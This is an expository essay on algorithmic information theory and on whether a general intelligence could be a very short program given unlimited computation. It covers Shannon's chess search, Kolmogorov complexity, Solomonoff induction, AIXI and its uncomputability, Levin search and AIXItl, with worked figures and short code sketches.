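# Whether a general intelligence could be written in very few lines of code, given enormous computing power

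## The claim and how program length is measured

Artificial general intelligence means a machine that can learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Researchers can use algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1960s, to ask how much text it takes to specify such a machine. Some of them hold that a page of code, or perhaps less, would be enough if the computer running it were powerful enough. Their claim concerns whether the difficulty of intelligence lies in knowing what to compute or in computing it efficiently, and doesn't imply that such a program would be practical on a real computer.

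### Chess as a worked example

A program can play perfect chess by listing every legal move from the current position, then every legal reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, giving each position the value of the best option for the player whose turn it is. Programmers call this minimax search. The search needs perhaps ten lines of code, and the rules of movement a few dozen more.

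Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described this procedure and noted that it must come to an end, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. He also worked out why nobody could run it. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by roughly 1,000, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, Shannon put the time needed for the first move at over 10^90 years. (His figures actually give something like 10^106, and 40 moves is itself too few, since the games he had in mind ended in resignation and the machine has to go on to checkmate.)

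Much of that work is repetition, because different orders of moves lead to the same position. A program that stores its results has to evaluate each position only once, but it needs a gigantic memory. The work then depends on the number of legal positions, which is about 4.8 × 10^44 (up to a hundred times more if the program must also track the fifty-move count). The computer scientist John Tromp estimated this number by sampling from a set of 8.73 × 10^45 candidate positions. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) lists the size of that set as an upper bound, alongside an older one of 1.78 × 10^46. Tromp drew a million candidates at random, and he and Peter Österlund found that 56,011 of them, or about 5.6%, were legal. With a small correction for double counting, that gives (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44 at 95% confidence, the figure Tromp posted in the forum thread *On the number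 of chess positions*. A computer that checked 10^18 positions a second would need about 1.5 × 10^19 years to check them all, about a billion times the age of the universe.

Nobody knows the result of perfect play from the opening position in chess. Yeni Akit's *Yapay zekâ matematiğin en zor problemlerine kafa tutuyor ama satrancı hâlâ çözemiyor* explains for general readers that the strongest engines don't try to examine every continuation. A phone engine that can beat any human searches a small, well-chosen part of the tree and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. The network's weights, which are numbers set by training, take up megabytes. They make the engine many thousands of times longer than the perfect player, which can't be run in practice.

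Shannon mentioned a still longer program, a "dictionary" listing the right move for every position. It would do almost no computing, but he estimated that it would need 10^43 entries. He also gave the example of Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, where a short rule is also fast. One writes the number of matches in each pile in binary, with the numbers lined up in columns, and if every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is in a losing position. As far as anyone knows, shorter chess programs have to be slower, but this isn't true of every problem, and it is an open question whether it is true of intelligence.

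### The claim

*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the theory of AI alignment, uses chess as its central example of an "unbounded solution", a program that solves a problem on an impossibly large computer. Even Shannon's unbounded solution to chess was an advance in understanding. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess at all, since no move necessarily follows from the one before. Yet the computer Deep Blue did not defeat the world champion Garry Kasparov until 47 years after Shannon's paper.

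The same article says that intelligence also has an unbounded solution, a "simple Python program" that one should expect to behave superintelligently given enough computing power. The claim assumes that the agent can compute without limit but its environment can't, that the agent doesn't modify itself, that only sensory inputs and motor outputs pass between agent and environment, and that the agent's goal is to maximise a reward signal it receives through its senses.

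Anna Salamon gave a more exact version in a help request posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December 2010 (the index page *AIXI* lists it under her name and that date). She wanted to know the program length of computable approximations to AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. She defined k(x, y) as the length of the shortest program that reaches intelligence x using at most y steps of computation. She claimed, tentatively and with caveats, that as y grows without limit, k(x, y) becomes small for any x that a computable program can attain. She asked whether anyone could replace "small" with a number.

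Allowing more steps never increases k, the length of the shortest program, because a program doesn't have to use all the steps it is allowed. Since k counts bits, it is a whole number that can't fall below zero, so it can decrease only a finite number of times. For every achievable x, there is therefore a finite number of steps beyond which more computation doesn't allow a shorter program. The claim is about how small k is at that point. It doesn't specify how many steps are needed to get there, and that number was already absurdly large for chess.

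Salamon also worked on a related but separate question with Rayhawk and Kramár. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence* (2010), they asked how far *efficient* algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, rather than being a collection of special-case solutions. This question concerns k(x, y) when y is modest. A low k at enormous y doesn't answer it, just as a ten-line minimax program didn't show how to build Deep Blue.

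### Programs, machines and Kolmogorov complexity

A program here is a string of bits that a particular computer runs. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given a description of that computer. Laptops are universal, apart from their limited memory. Program length is counted in bits on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine. The first billion digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a few lines of code can calculate them. The results of a billion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because nothing shorter than a full list would specify them.

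K does not count running time or memory. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* imagines a program of about 400 bits that simulates a universe, in which life evolves and eventually builds a civilisation spanning galaxies. By this measure, the whole civilisation contains about 400 bits. One mind inside it contains far more, because a program that outputs only that mind must also specify where to find it. The 400 bits are a guess, which Yudkowsky thought too high, but the reasoning is sound. A short program can therefore produce intelligence somewhere in its simulation without being a program that one can give a problem to and get an answer from.

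How much does K depend on the reference machine? Take two universal machines, U and V, and write an interpreter for V as a program for U. Let its length be c bits. Any program for V becomes a program for U if one puts the interpreter in front of it, so for every x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

and c is the same whatever x is. This is the invariance theorem. For very long objects it makes the choice of machine almost irrelevant, since a few hundred bits hardly matter to something that takes a billion.

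The choice of machine matters a great deal for short programs. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) calculates how many bits a change of machine can add, using two very simple reference machines. One runs lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, and the other runs combinatory logic, which builds every program out of two symbols. Moving from combinatory logic to lambda calculus adds at most 130 bits, and the reverse move adds at most 617. These figures are unusually small. Tromp's interpreter for lambda calculus, written in lambda calculus, takes 210 bits, whereas the physicist Roger Penrose needed 5,495 bits to encode a universal Turing machine in the format he chose. If a general intelligence were 1,000 bits long, switching between Tromp's two machines could increase its length by more than half, and with a less compact machine the interpreter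 could be several times longer than the program.

The theorem also applies to a universal computer with a single built-in instruction that runs a finished artificial mind. On that computer, the program for general intelligence would be one instruction long, and c would account for all the length instead. The claim is therefore trivial unless the reference machine is simple.

A similar worry about the choice of machine arises in Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, where a learner gives more initial weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the standard reply, which is that learners that start from different machines come to agree as data accumulate. Neth argues that this reply fits badly with the use of computable approximations. Even if the reply works for prediction, it doesn't help with program length, because the length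 of one short program on one machine is a fixed number, and later evidence can't remove its dependence on the choice of machine.

### From lines of code to bits

Most people who make the claim informally measure program length in lines. If a line averages 40 characters, at 8 bits each, a 100-line program has 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. Much of that is layout, long variable names and repeated keywords, which are there for human readers. An ordinary file compressor might reduce the program to a third of its size, or roughly 10,000 bits, though a strict count would add the length of the decompressor unless the reference machine already has one.

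An encoding designed for brevity takes fewer bits. Tromp's paper contains a program of about 65 lines that, among other things, evaluates arbitrary lambda calculus expressions. In his binary code the program is 2,288 bits long, or about 35 bits a line, and at that density 100 lines would take about 3,500 bits. The number of bits used for each symbol can alone make a large difference. Tromp also cites an interpreter of 423 instructions, written in a language with only eight distinct instructions. Three bits can encode each instruction, so the program needs 1,269 bits, compared with 3,384 if it were stored as ordinary text at 8 bits a symbol.

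"A hundred lines" can therefore mean anything from about 3,500 to 32,000 bits, so a claim in lines is accurate only to within a factor of ten. Built-in operations make it even less precise. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had written a counterpart to Tromp's 2,288-bit program in a version of the language LISP that supplied the hardest part ready-made. His program took 2,872 bits, and he could shorten it to 2,104 only by adding another ready-made operation to the language. A line of modern code that calls a mathematics library relies on ready-made operations on a much larger scale, and an accurate count includes the library code it uses.

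### Three readings of "enormous"

"Enough computing power" can mean three things.

- **Unlimited computation.** The machine may carry out infinitely many steps before it answers. AIXI belongs here. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, is explicit that the theory of such agents assumes infinite resources, and that nobody can implement them directly for that reason.
- **Finite but arbitrarily large computation.** Every answer must arrive after a finite number of steps, but there is no ceiling on the number. Perfect chess belongs here, and so does k(x, y), in which y is always some finite number.
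- **Computation that physics allows.** Energy, space and time put a ceiling on y.

A large enough finite computer could not approximate AIXI as closely as anybody liked. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can keep revising its answer about what AIXI would choose and be certain to settle on the right one eventually, even if an onlooker may never know that it has settled. The paper does give a limit-computable version whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best possible. AIXI's short definition therefore doesn't by itself establish anything about k. To do that, someone has to produce a program that finishes and count its bits.

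### Code, data and the trained system

The phone chess engine has two parts, a program text that people wrote and a file of weights produced by training. Many AI systems look short if one counts only the text, but long if one counts everything needed to run them. Both counts are legitimate, but they measure different things, and people who disagree about how long an intelligent program must be are sometimes using different counts.

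Kolmogorov complexity gives a way to relate them. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates evolution among 10^44 organisms and prints out the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its complexity is no greater than the length of the program, since running the program is one way to produce it. The same holds for weights. Anyone with the training code, the training data and the random numbers used along the way can run the training again and get the same file, so

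K(weights) ≤ training code + training data + random numbers + a constant.

A chess engine that learns only from games against itself needs no outside data. Its weights fill megabytes, but if a short formula generates the random numbers used in training, their Kolmogorov complexity is no more than that of the modest program that trains the engine. If a system learned from a large body of human writing, that writing also counts towards its length. For an agent that keeps learning as it runs, we must also decide whether to count the observations it makes after it is switched on. In k(x, y) they don't count, so only the initial program has to be short.

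### Two meanings of general intelligence

That leaves x. Salamon took it from a measure that Legg and Hutter had proposed, which scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments. An environment here is any program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. One with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth; one of 30 bits has about a billionth.

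The measure is very useful for this subject because it expresses intelligence as a single number, defined without reference to people. But it also depends on the choice of reference machine, and more strongly than program length does, because K is now in an exponent. Tromp's 130 bits would add little to a program's length, but could change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2^130, or about 10^39.

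The other meaning, which most people have in mind, is roughly human-level competence across the range of tasks people can do. This doesn't obviously reduce to one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against ranking AI systems on a single scale of intelligence, and expect them to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. On this meaning, x has to be a list of pass marks, one for each task, and the program must meet all of them.

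The claim is easier to believe on the Legg–Hutter measure than on the human one. Human tasks require many particular facts, such as the vocabulary of French or the layout of a hospital, which no short program contains and an agent therefore has to learn. In the Legg–Hutter sum, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, so failing in it completely would barely lower an agent's score.

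## AIXI: a short definition that needs unlimited computation

The program for perfect chess is short because its author knows the rules of chess, and beyond those rules it needs only unlimited computing power. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pointed out that driving a car or surviving in the wild stays hard even with unlimited computation, because just defining those problems exactly is a challenge. A driver has no list of legal positions and no complete account of what other drivers may do. A program that searches ahead needs a way to predict the results of its actions, and nobody can supply one in advance for these problems.

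Hutter's solution was to have the agent learn the rules from experience. His agent, AIXI, combines a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with a search much like the one for chess.

### Solomonoff induction

Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give two rules that fit the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. In the first, the i-th number is i, so the next number is 5. In the second, the i-th number is i⁴ − 10i³ + 35i² − 49i + 24, so the next number is 29. Almost everyone prefers 5 because the rule behind it is simpler. Solomonoff made this preference exact by treating every program as a hypothesis and using program length to measure simplicity.

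1. List every program for the reference machine. Each program stands for the hypothesis that the data are whatever the program prints.
2. Give each program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that every extra bit halves the weight.
3. Remove every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1 next. The two totals, as shares of their sum, are the probabilities of 0 and 1.

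The weight of a program of ℓ bits, 2^(−ℓ), is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that a machine fed coin tosses in place of a program prints a sequence starting with x, and the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x).

A toy version with four programs shows the procedure at work on the data 0101.

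| Program | Output | Length | Weight | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat 0 | 000000… | 2 bits | 8/32 | removed at the second bit |
| B: repeat 01 | 010101… | 3 bits | 4/32 | remains |
| C: repeat 010 | 010010… | 4 bits | 2/32 | removed at the fourth bit |
| D: repeat 01011 | 010110… | 5 bits | 1/32 | remains |

After the opening 0, all four programs still fit. A has more weight than the other three together, so the prediction for the second bit is 0, with probability 8/15. The second bit is 1, which removes A. The remaining programs all correctly print 0 for the third bit. For the fourth bit, B and D print 1 and C prints 0, so the probability of 1 is 5/7. The fourth bit is 1, which removes C. For the fifth bit, B prints 0 and D prints 1. B has four times D's weight, so the prediction is 0, with probability 4/5. In the full version, infinitely many programs remain after any data,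 because one can always write another program that prints the data and then continues differently.

Someone who always guesses the bit that this predictor gives the higher probability makes at most K mistakes on an infinite sequence, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The data never rule out that program, so M of the data never falls below 2^(−K). M of the data is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the actual bits. Each mistake means that the actual bit had a probability of one half or less, which at least halves the product, and that can happen at most K times.

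*Universal Learning*, a set of lecture notes, proves a similar bound on the size of the errors. It starts from the inequality (1 − a)² ≤ −½ ln a, applies it to the probability of each actual bit, and adds up the results:

Σ_k (1 − M(x_k | x_1…x_(k−1)))² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K ≈ 0.35 K.

The total is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. A similar bound holds on average if the sequence is partly random but follows a computable probability distribution. In that case, K is the complexity of the distribution.

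For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the bound allows only a thousand mistakes ever, which is a strong guarantee. It is much weaker for a world that takes a billion bits to describe, since it then allows a billion mistakes. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes occur.

### From prediction to action

An agent also has to act. Agent and environment take turns, as in the Legg–Hutter measure: in cycle k the agent outputs an action a_k and receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. AIXI chooses its action in cycle k by this equation, where U is the reference machine:

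a_k = argmax_(a_k) Σ_(o_k r_k) … max_(a_m) Σ_(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_(q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m) 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the right.

- **2^(−ℓ(q))** is the weight of an environment program q that is ℓ(q) bits long, exactly as in Solomonoff induction.
- **The sum over q** adds the weights of all programs that print the observations and rewards o_1r_1…o_mr_m when they receive the actions a_1…a_m. Cycles 1 to k − 1 have already happened, so this sum leaves out every program that experience has refuted.
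- **[r_k + … + r_m]** is the total reward from now until cycle m, the last one that the agent plans for.
- **The alternating Σ and max** look ahead one cycle at a time. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the agent's best action given what it will have seen by then.
- **argmax** means that AIXI outputs the action with which the best plan begins.

In the next cycle the agent repeats the whole calculation with a longer history. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*, a blog post for readers baffled by all the sums, presents the equation as the obvious one for maximising expected reward in a discrete, finite environment under Solomonoff's prior. The equation also closely resembles the chess program, except that AIXI takes a weighted average of the environment's replies, while minimax assumes the opponent's best reply. Hutter noted in his original 2000 paper, *A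 Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, that an agent that knows it faces a minimax player ends up playing minimax itself. AIXI doesn't know the rules and has to learn them by playing.

The equation has no separate instruction to explore, because looking ahead already leads AIXI to explore when that raises its expected reward. Suppose only two environment programs remain, with weights in the ratio 4 to 1, like B and D above. The left lever pays ½ in both. The right lever pays 1 in the lighter program and nothing in the heavier one. With one cycle left, the right lever pays only 1/5 on average, so AIXI pulls the left. With ten cycles left, pulling left throughout earns 5. Pulling right once and then staying with the better lever earns 1/5 × 10 + 4/5 × 9 × ½ = 5.6 on average, so AIXI starts with the right lever.

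Hutter calls AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and says there are strong arguments for this claim. One formal result is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This property is fairly weak, since an agent can have it and still do badly in many environments. Hutter's slides also mention a "heaven and hell" example, in which one early action leads to reward forever and another leads to none. The agent can't know beforehand which is which, and it can't go back.

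### How much text the definition takes

The equation fits on two lines, but it uses symbols that code would have to spell out. The Python below spells them out, but it uses only programs of up to n bits and stops each one after n steps, so every call finishes.

```
def weight(acts, percs, n):
    return sum(Fraction(1, 2**len(q)) for q in programs(n)
               if run(q, acts, n) == percs)

def expect(acts, percs, k, m, n):
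    return sum(value(acts, percs + [e], k, m, n) for e in PERCEPTS)

def value(acts, percs, k, m, n):
    if len(percs) == m:
        return weight(acts, percs, n) * sum(r for o, r in percs[k:])
    return max(expect(acts + [a], percs, k, m, n) for a in ACTIONS)

def choose(acts, percs, m, n):
    return max(ACTIONS, key=lambda a:
               expect(acts + [a], percs, len(percs), m, n))
```

A "percept" here is an observation together with its reward. As n grows without limit, `weight` approaches the weight AIXI uses. The listing leaves out `programs`, which generates all valid programs up to a given length, and `run`, which interprets a program for a limited number of steps. An interpreter can be very short, such as Tromp's 210-bit one for lambda calculus, but `run` must also count steps and pass in the actions. With both functions included, the code still fits easily on a page.

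That agrees with the best-known estimate, from Yudkowsky (2015), who introduced AIXI as a recipe for superintelligence that takes unlimited computing power and "one page of Python code". His page is for AIXI itself and assumes a machine that can finish infinitely long calculations. If a page holds 50 lines, it comes to between 1,750 and 16,000 bits at the densities given earlier for tightly encoded and ordinary code. Informal guesses by programmers go higher, to a few hundred lines of C for AIXI. For AIXItl, the version with limits on program length and running time, they range from one page to about 300 lines. None of these estimates is a count of bits on a stated reference machine, which is what Salamon had asked for.

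Measuring working software can't settle the matter either. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that runs on an ordinary computer and learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. One compiled copy took up about 3 megabytes, nearly all of it mathematics libraries. But the agent considers a far narrower class of hypotheses than all programs, so it is shorter than AIXI has to be and less capable than AIXI would be.

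### Why no computer can run it

Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs print a sequence that starts with x. Some programs print part of x and then keep running without printing anything. Such a program may print the next bit after a billion steps or never print again, and no general method can determine which.

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it. Suppose that a program H could. Then one could write a program that applies H to its own text and does the opposite, running for ever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about that program, so no such H can exist.

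As n grows in the listing above, more programs have time to print x, so the total weight can only rise towards the true value of M. The total doesn't show how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for n steps might still print the right bit at step n + 1. No computable rule gives an n that is certain to be large enough for a chosen accuracy, because such a rule would make M computable, which it is not.

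AIXI is much further out of reach than perfect chess. The Arbital dialogue *Solomonoff induction* defines a hypercomputer as an ideal machine that runs any *finite* computation immediately. Such a machine could play perfect chess but couldn't run AIXI, whose sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. Yudkowsky writes that AIXI needs a high-level halting oracle. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program stops, and a high-level one can also do this for programs that consult weaker oracles.

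The arithmetical hierarchy is a scale of how uncomputable something is. Computable functions are at the bottom. Limit-computable functions, whose values a program can approach by revising its guesses, are one level up. Whether a program stops is limit computable, because one can guess "no" while running the program and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but nobody can be sure that a "no" is final. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach, and that everything above it needs some form of halting oracle.

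Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. M gives some probability to the sequence ending, since some programs print the data and then nothing more. Solomonoff therefore rescaled the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1 while keeping their ratio, and the rescaled version is limit computable.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit computable, though Hutter's 2000 paper had called it "uncomputable or, at best, approximable". The difficulty can arise when two actions have exactly the same expected reward. Better and better estimates may put one ahead, then the other, forever, so the choice never settles. Leike and Hutter's near-optimal version, with its margin ε, avoids this. It can keep its current choice until another action looks better by a clear margin, so it stops switching once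 the estimates are accurate enough. The thesis holds that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, which would rule out AIXI as first defined and admit the ε version. Even the ε version isn't a usable agent, because an agent has to act at a particular moment and can't know whether its choice has settled.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a very short general intelligence, as far as AIXI supports it, depends on six premises.

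| Premise | Support | Needs unlimited computation? |
|---|---|---|
| One can state any task that calls for intelligence as earning reward from an environment | Hutter's versions of prediction, games, optimisation and learning from examples | No |
| The environment is computable, or follows a computable probability distribution | An assumption about the world | No |
| Solomonoff induction learns to predict any such environment | Proved, with the error bound above | The theorem doesn't, but exact predictions do |
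| An agent that predicts in this way and maximises expected reward acts intelligently | Partly proved | Yes, for exact choices |
| The definition is short on a simple reference machine | The listing above | No |
| A machine can carry out the definition | True only of an imaginary machine | Yes |

AIXI assumes that its environment is computable. This rules out an environment containing a second AIXI, because AIXI is not computable and so isn't among its own hypotheses.

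Computing power aside, the weakest step is the one from prediction to action. The error bound covers the results of actions the agent takes, but not of those it never tries. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from some action may therefore avoid it forever and never discover the mistake. How likely this is depends on the prior. The reward must also come from outside the equation. Leike's thesis describes a limit-computable agent that explores more deliberately and is "weakly asymptotically optimal", which means roughly that its average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks to zero over time. A short definition can therefore include a partial remedy, but following it exactly still needs unlimited computation.

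No finite amount of computation can carry out AIXI's definition, so the argument needs a substitute for it. The obvious one is to run every program up to some length for some number of steps and use the output of the best. Hutter's 2000 paper compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare. Running all the programs takes very little code. Hutter noted that the difficult part is picking out the best output in a limited time. Any short program that finishes is also limited by Legg's proof that powerful predictors must be long.

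## Short programs that search all other programs in finite time

### Generating a program and selecting it

A program that runs every other program takes only a few lines:

```
n = 1
while True:
    for p in first_programs(n):
        run p for one more step
    n = n + 1
```

A short program can run all other programs by dovetailing. In each round, it adds one new program and runs one more step of every earlier one, so a program that never stops can't hold up the rest. If a program for general intelligence exists, the dovetailer will reach any given step of it in finite time. But, as with Yudkowsky's 400-bit universe, nothing indicates which of the dovetailer's countless outputs to use.

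Writing the index of the right program into the code would not make the code shorter. There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so an index that singles one out takes about l bits itself. Dovetailing shortens the code only if a test shorter than the right program can recognise it.

Some tests are very short, such as "these two numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to give x", which is a complete test for factoring x. A test made of examples is usually much longer. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) considers the simplest kind of search, which tries programs in order of length and returns the first one that fits all the examples. The number of examples sufficient to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the length of the program. If some program of 1,000 characters is always right, then by the paper's formula about 490,000 random examples are enough to find, with 95%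 confidence, a program that is right 99% of the time. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a list anywhere near that long is far longer than the program it is used to find.

A short program can test agents on the Legg–Hutter measure. It runs each candidate agent in every environment program of up to n bits for n steps, caps the total reward from each environment at 1, weights it by 2^(−length of the environment program), and keeps the agent with the highest sum. If rewards are never negative, extra steps can only add to the sum, so the test never overstates an agent's score on this version of the measure. With a large enough n, the winner scores almost as well as the best candidate. The search is finite and its code is short, but the code must also contain n, and some very large numbers take many bits to specify. A test of human-level competence would be much longer, because somebody would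 have to supply the tasks.

### Levin search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method for problems whose answers are easy to check. The problem is to find a y for which g(y) = x, where g is a function that a computer can evaluate quickly. In factoring, g is multiplication. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks whatever they print. One way to arrange this is in phases:

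```
for i in 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for every program p shorter than i bits:
        run p on x for 2^(i - length of p) steps
        if p printed some y with g(y) = x:
            return y
```

Suppose a program of ℓ bits finds and checks the answer in T steps. It gets enough time in the first phase i for which 2^(i − ℓ) is at least T, and in that phase 2^i is at most 2 · 2^ℓ · T. Each phase takes about 2^i steps, because the programs' shares add up to at most 1, and the earlier phases together take no longer than the last one. The total is therefore within a small factor of 2^ℓ · T.

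The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on x, so Levin search is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor, even if nobody knows what the best program is. But the constant is huge. If the best program is 100 bits long and takes one second, the bound is 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) discusses an even simpler schedule, in which the first program on a list gets every second step, the next program gets half of the remaining steps, and so on. This schedule is slower than the phased search above by at most a constant factor, even though the k-th program gets only one step in 2^k, because the phased search is also a program on the list.

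Silva (2026) proved in *The program is still there* that a large class of searches can't avoid the factor 2^ℓ. These searches learn about a candidate program only from its score, which is how much of a target sequence it reproduces. The class includes evolutionary methods and Levin search. In the worst case, and under certain conditions, they have to score close to 2^K candidates, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Building knowledge of the problem into the search helps, but each bit of knowledge at most halves the remaining work.

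A search that examines the data directly can avoid this limit on some problems. In one of Silva's examples, the target sequence encodes a hidden binary number of k digits, and every wrong guess scores zero. Guessing takes about 2^(k−1) tries on average, while a few arithmetic operations per digit recover the number from the first term. Silva's system combines guessing with direct examination of the data. It accepts a program only if the program is shorter than the data and predicts terms held back from the search. It found such programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences. Its shortcuts work only for some kinds of program. If functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers assume, every fast method will miss some short, fast programs.

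Levin search doesn't apply directly to an agent, because there is no quick way to check that an action was the best one available. Hutter lists reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) among the problems that don't fit the form g(y) = x.

### Hutter's algorithm for well-defined problems

Hutter's own algorithm replaces the check on each answer with a proof about the program. The main idea, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, is to search through all proofs instead of all programs. The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program p* that solves it. Three processes then run in parallel on the input x:

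```
A (10% of the time): go through all possible proofs.
    If one proves that p always gives the same answer as p*
    and takes at most t(x) steps, add (p, t) to a list.

B (10%): calculate t(x) for everything on the list.
    Remember the program with the lowest limit as "fastest".

C (80%): for k = 1, 2, 4, 8, ...:
    run "fastest" on x for k steps.
    If it finishes, print its answer and stop A, B and C.
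```

For every program p with a provable time limit t(x), the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the schedule. Restarting with doubled limits can waste up to a factor of 4, and process C has only four fifths of the time, which gives 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5.

Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Given only that method as p*, the algorithm would find the known method that takes about n^2.81 steps, or any faster one that has a proof. On large enough matrices, it would take at most about five times as long as the method it found.

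How large is "large enough" depends on c, the constant that Hutter's algorithm adds to the running time. If the shortest suitable proof has L bits, c is about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L², ignoring another constant. A 1,000-bit proof would fit into 125 characters of text, shorter than almost any proof of interest, yet it makes c about 10^309 steps. Adding a huge constant to the running time is better in theory than multiplying it by a huge constant, as Levin search does, but the wait for the first answer is impractical either way.

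Surprisingly, this means that the fastest program for a problem, up to a constant factor, is also among the shortest. Hutter's algorithm consists of p* and a fixed amount of extra text, and it is nearly as fast as any program whose correctness and speed can be proved. The result is consistent with chess, where the short programs are hopelessly slow, because the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit. Chess has a finite number of positions, so c can exceed the time needed to solve the whole game.

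Hutter says that the algorithm does not help with problems that lack an exact specification. AIXI is an exact specification of general intelligence, but it is uncomputable, so there is no slow program p* to start from.

### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl avoids this difficulty by comparing candidate programs with each other, so it never has to compute AIXI. In every cycle, each program outputs an action and a number w, its estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest w. To prevent programs from being chosen because of inflated estimates, it admits only those with a proof that w never exceeds the true expected reward, calculated with AIXI's weights.

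```
Set-up:
    for every string of up to l_P bits:
        if it proves that some program p never overrates itself,
        and p has at most l bits, keep p

Each cycle:
    run every kept program for at most t steps
    (if one doesn't finish in time, its estimate is 0)
    take the action that comes with the highest estimate
    receive the next observation and reward
```

The true expected reward is uncomputable, but a program can prove a lower bound on it by running environment programs for a while and counting only the rewards found so far. With more time, these bounds get arbitrarily close to the best possible value, so Hutter expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as its limits grow.

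Each cycle takes about t · 2^l steps, after a set-up of about l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps. With l = 100 bits and t = one billion steps, a single action takes about 1.27 × 10^39 steps, since 2^100 is about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that carried out 10^18 steps per second would need 40 trillion years, or nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The set-up would take far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. With l_P = 1,000, it takes about 10^307 steps.

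100 bits is only about 12 characters. If the shortest competent agent has 3,500 bits, the low estimate for 100 lines of tightly encoded code, each action takes about 10^1063 steps, far more than any physically possible computer could carry out.

Each extra bit in the agent that AIXItl has to find doubles AIXItl's running time but adds almost nothing to its length. AIXItl's text contains an interpreter, the axioms and rules of a formal logic, a proof checker, and the three numbers l, t and l_P. Only the numbers change, and they are short when written in binary. The number 100 takes 7 bits, 3,500 takes 12, and a million takes 20. This is AIXItl's strongest support for the claim that a very short program is enough.

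The theorem behind AIXItl covers every program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of at most l_P bits that it doesn't overrate itself. In every cycle, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any such program. If no competent agent exists within these limits, AIXItl won't be competent either. Hutter assumed that one exists and called this assumption "the very basis of AI".

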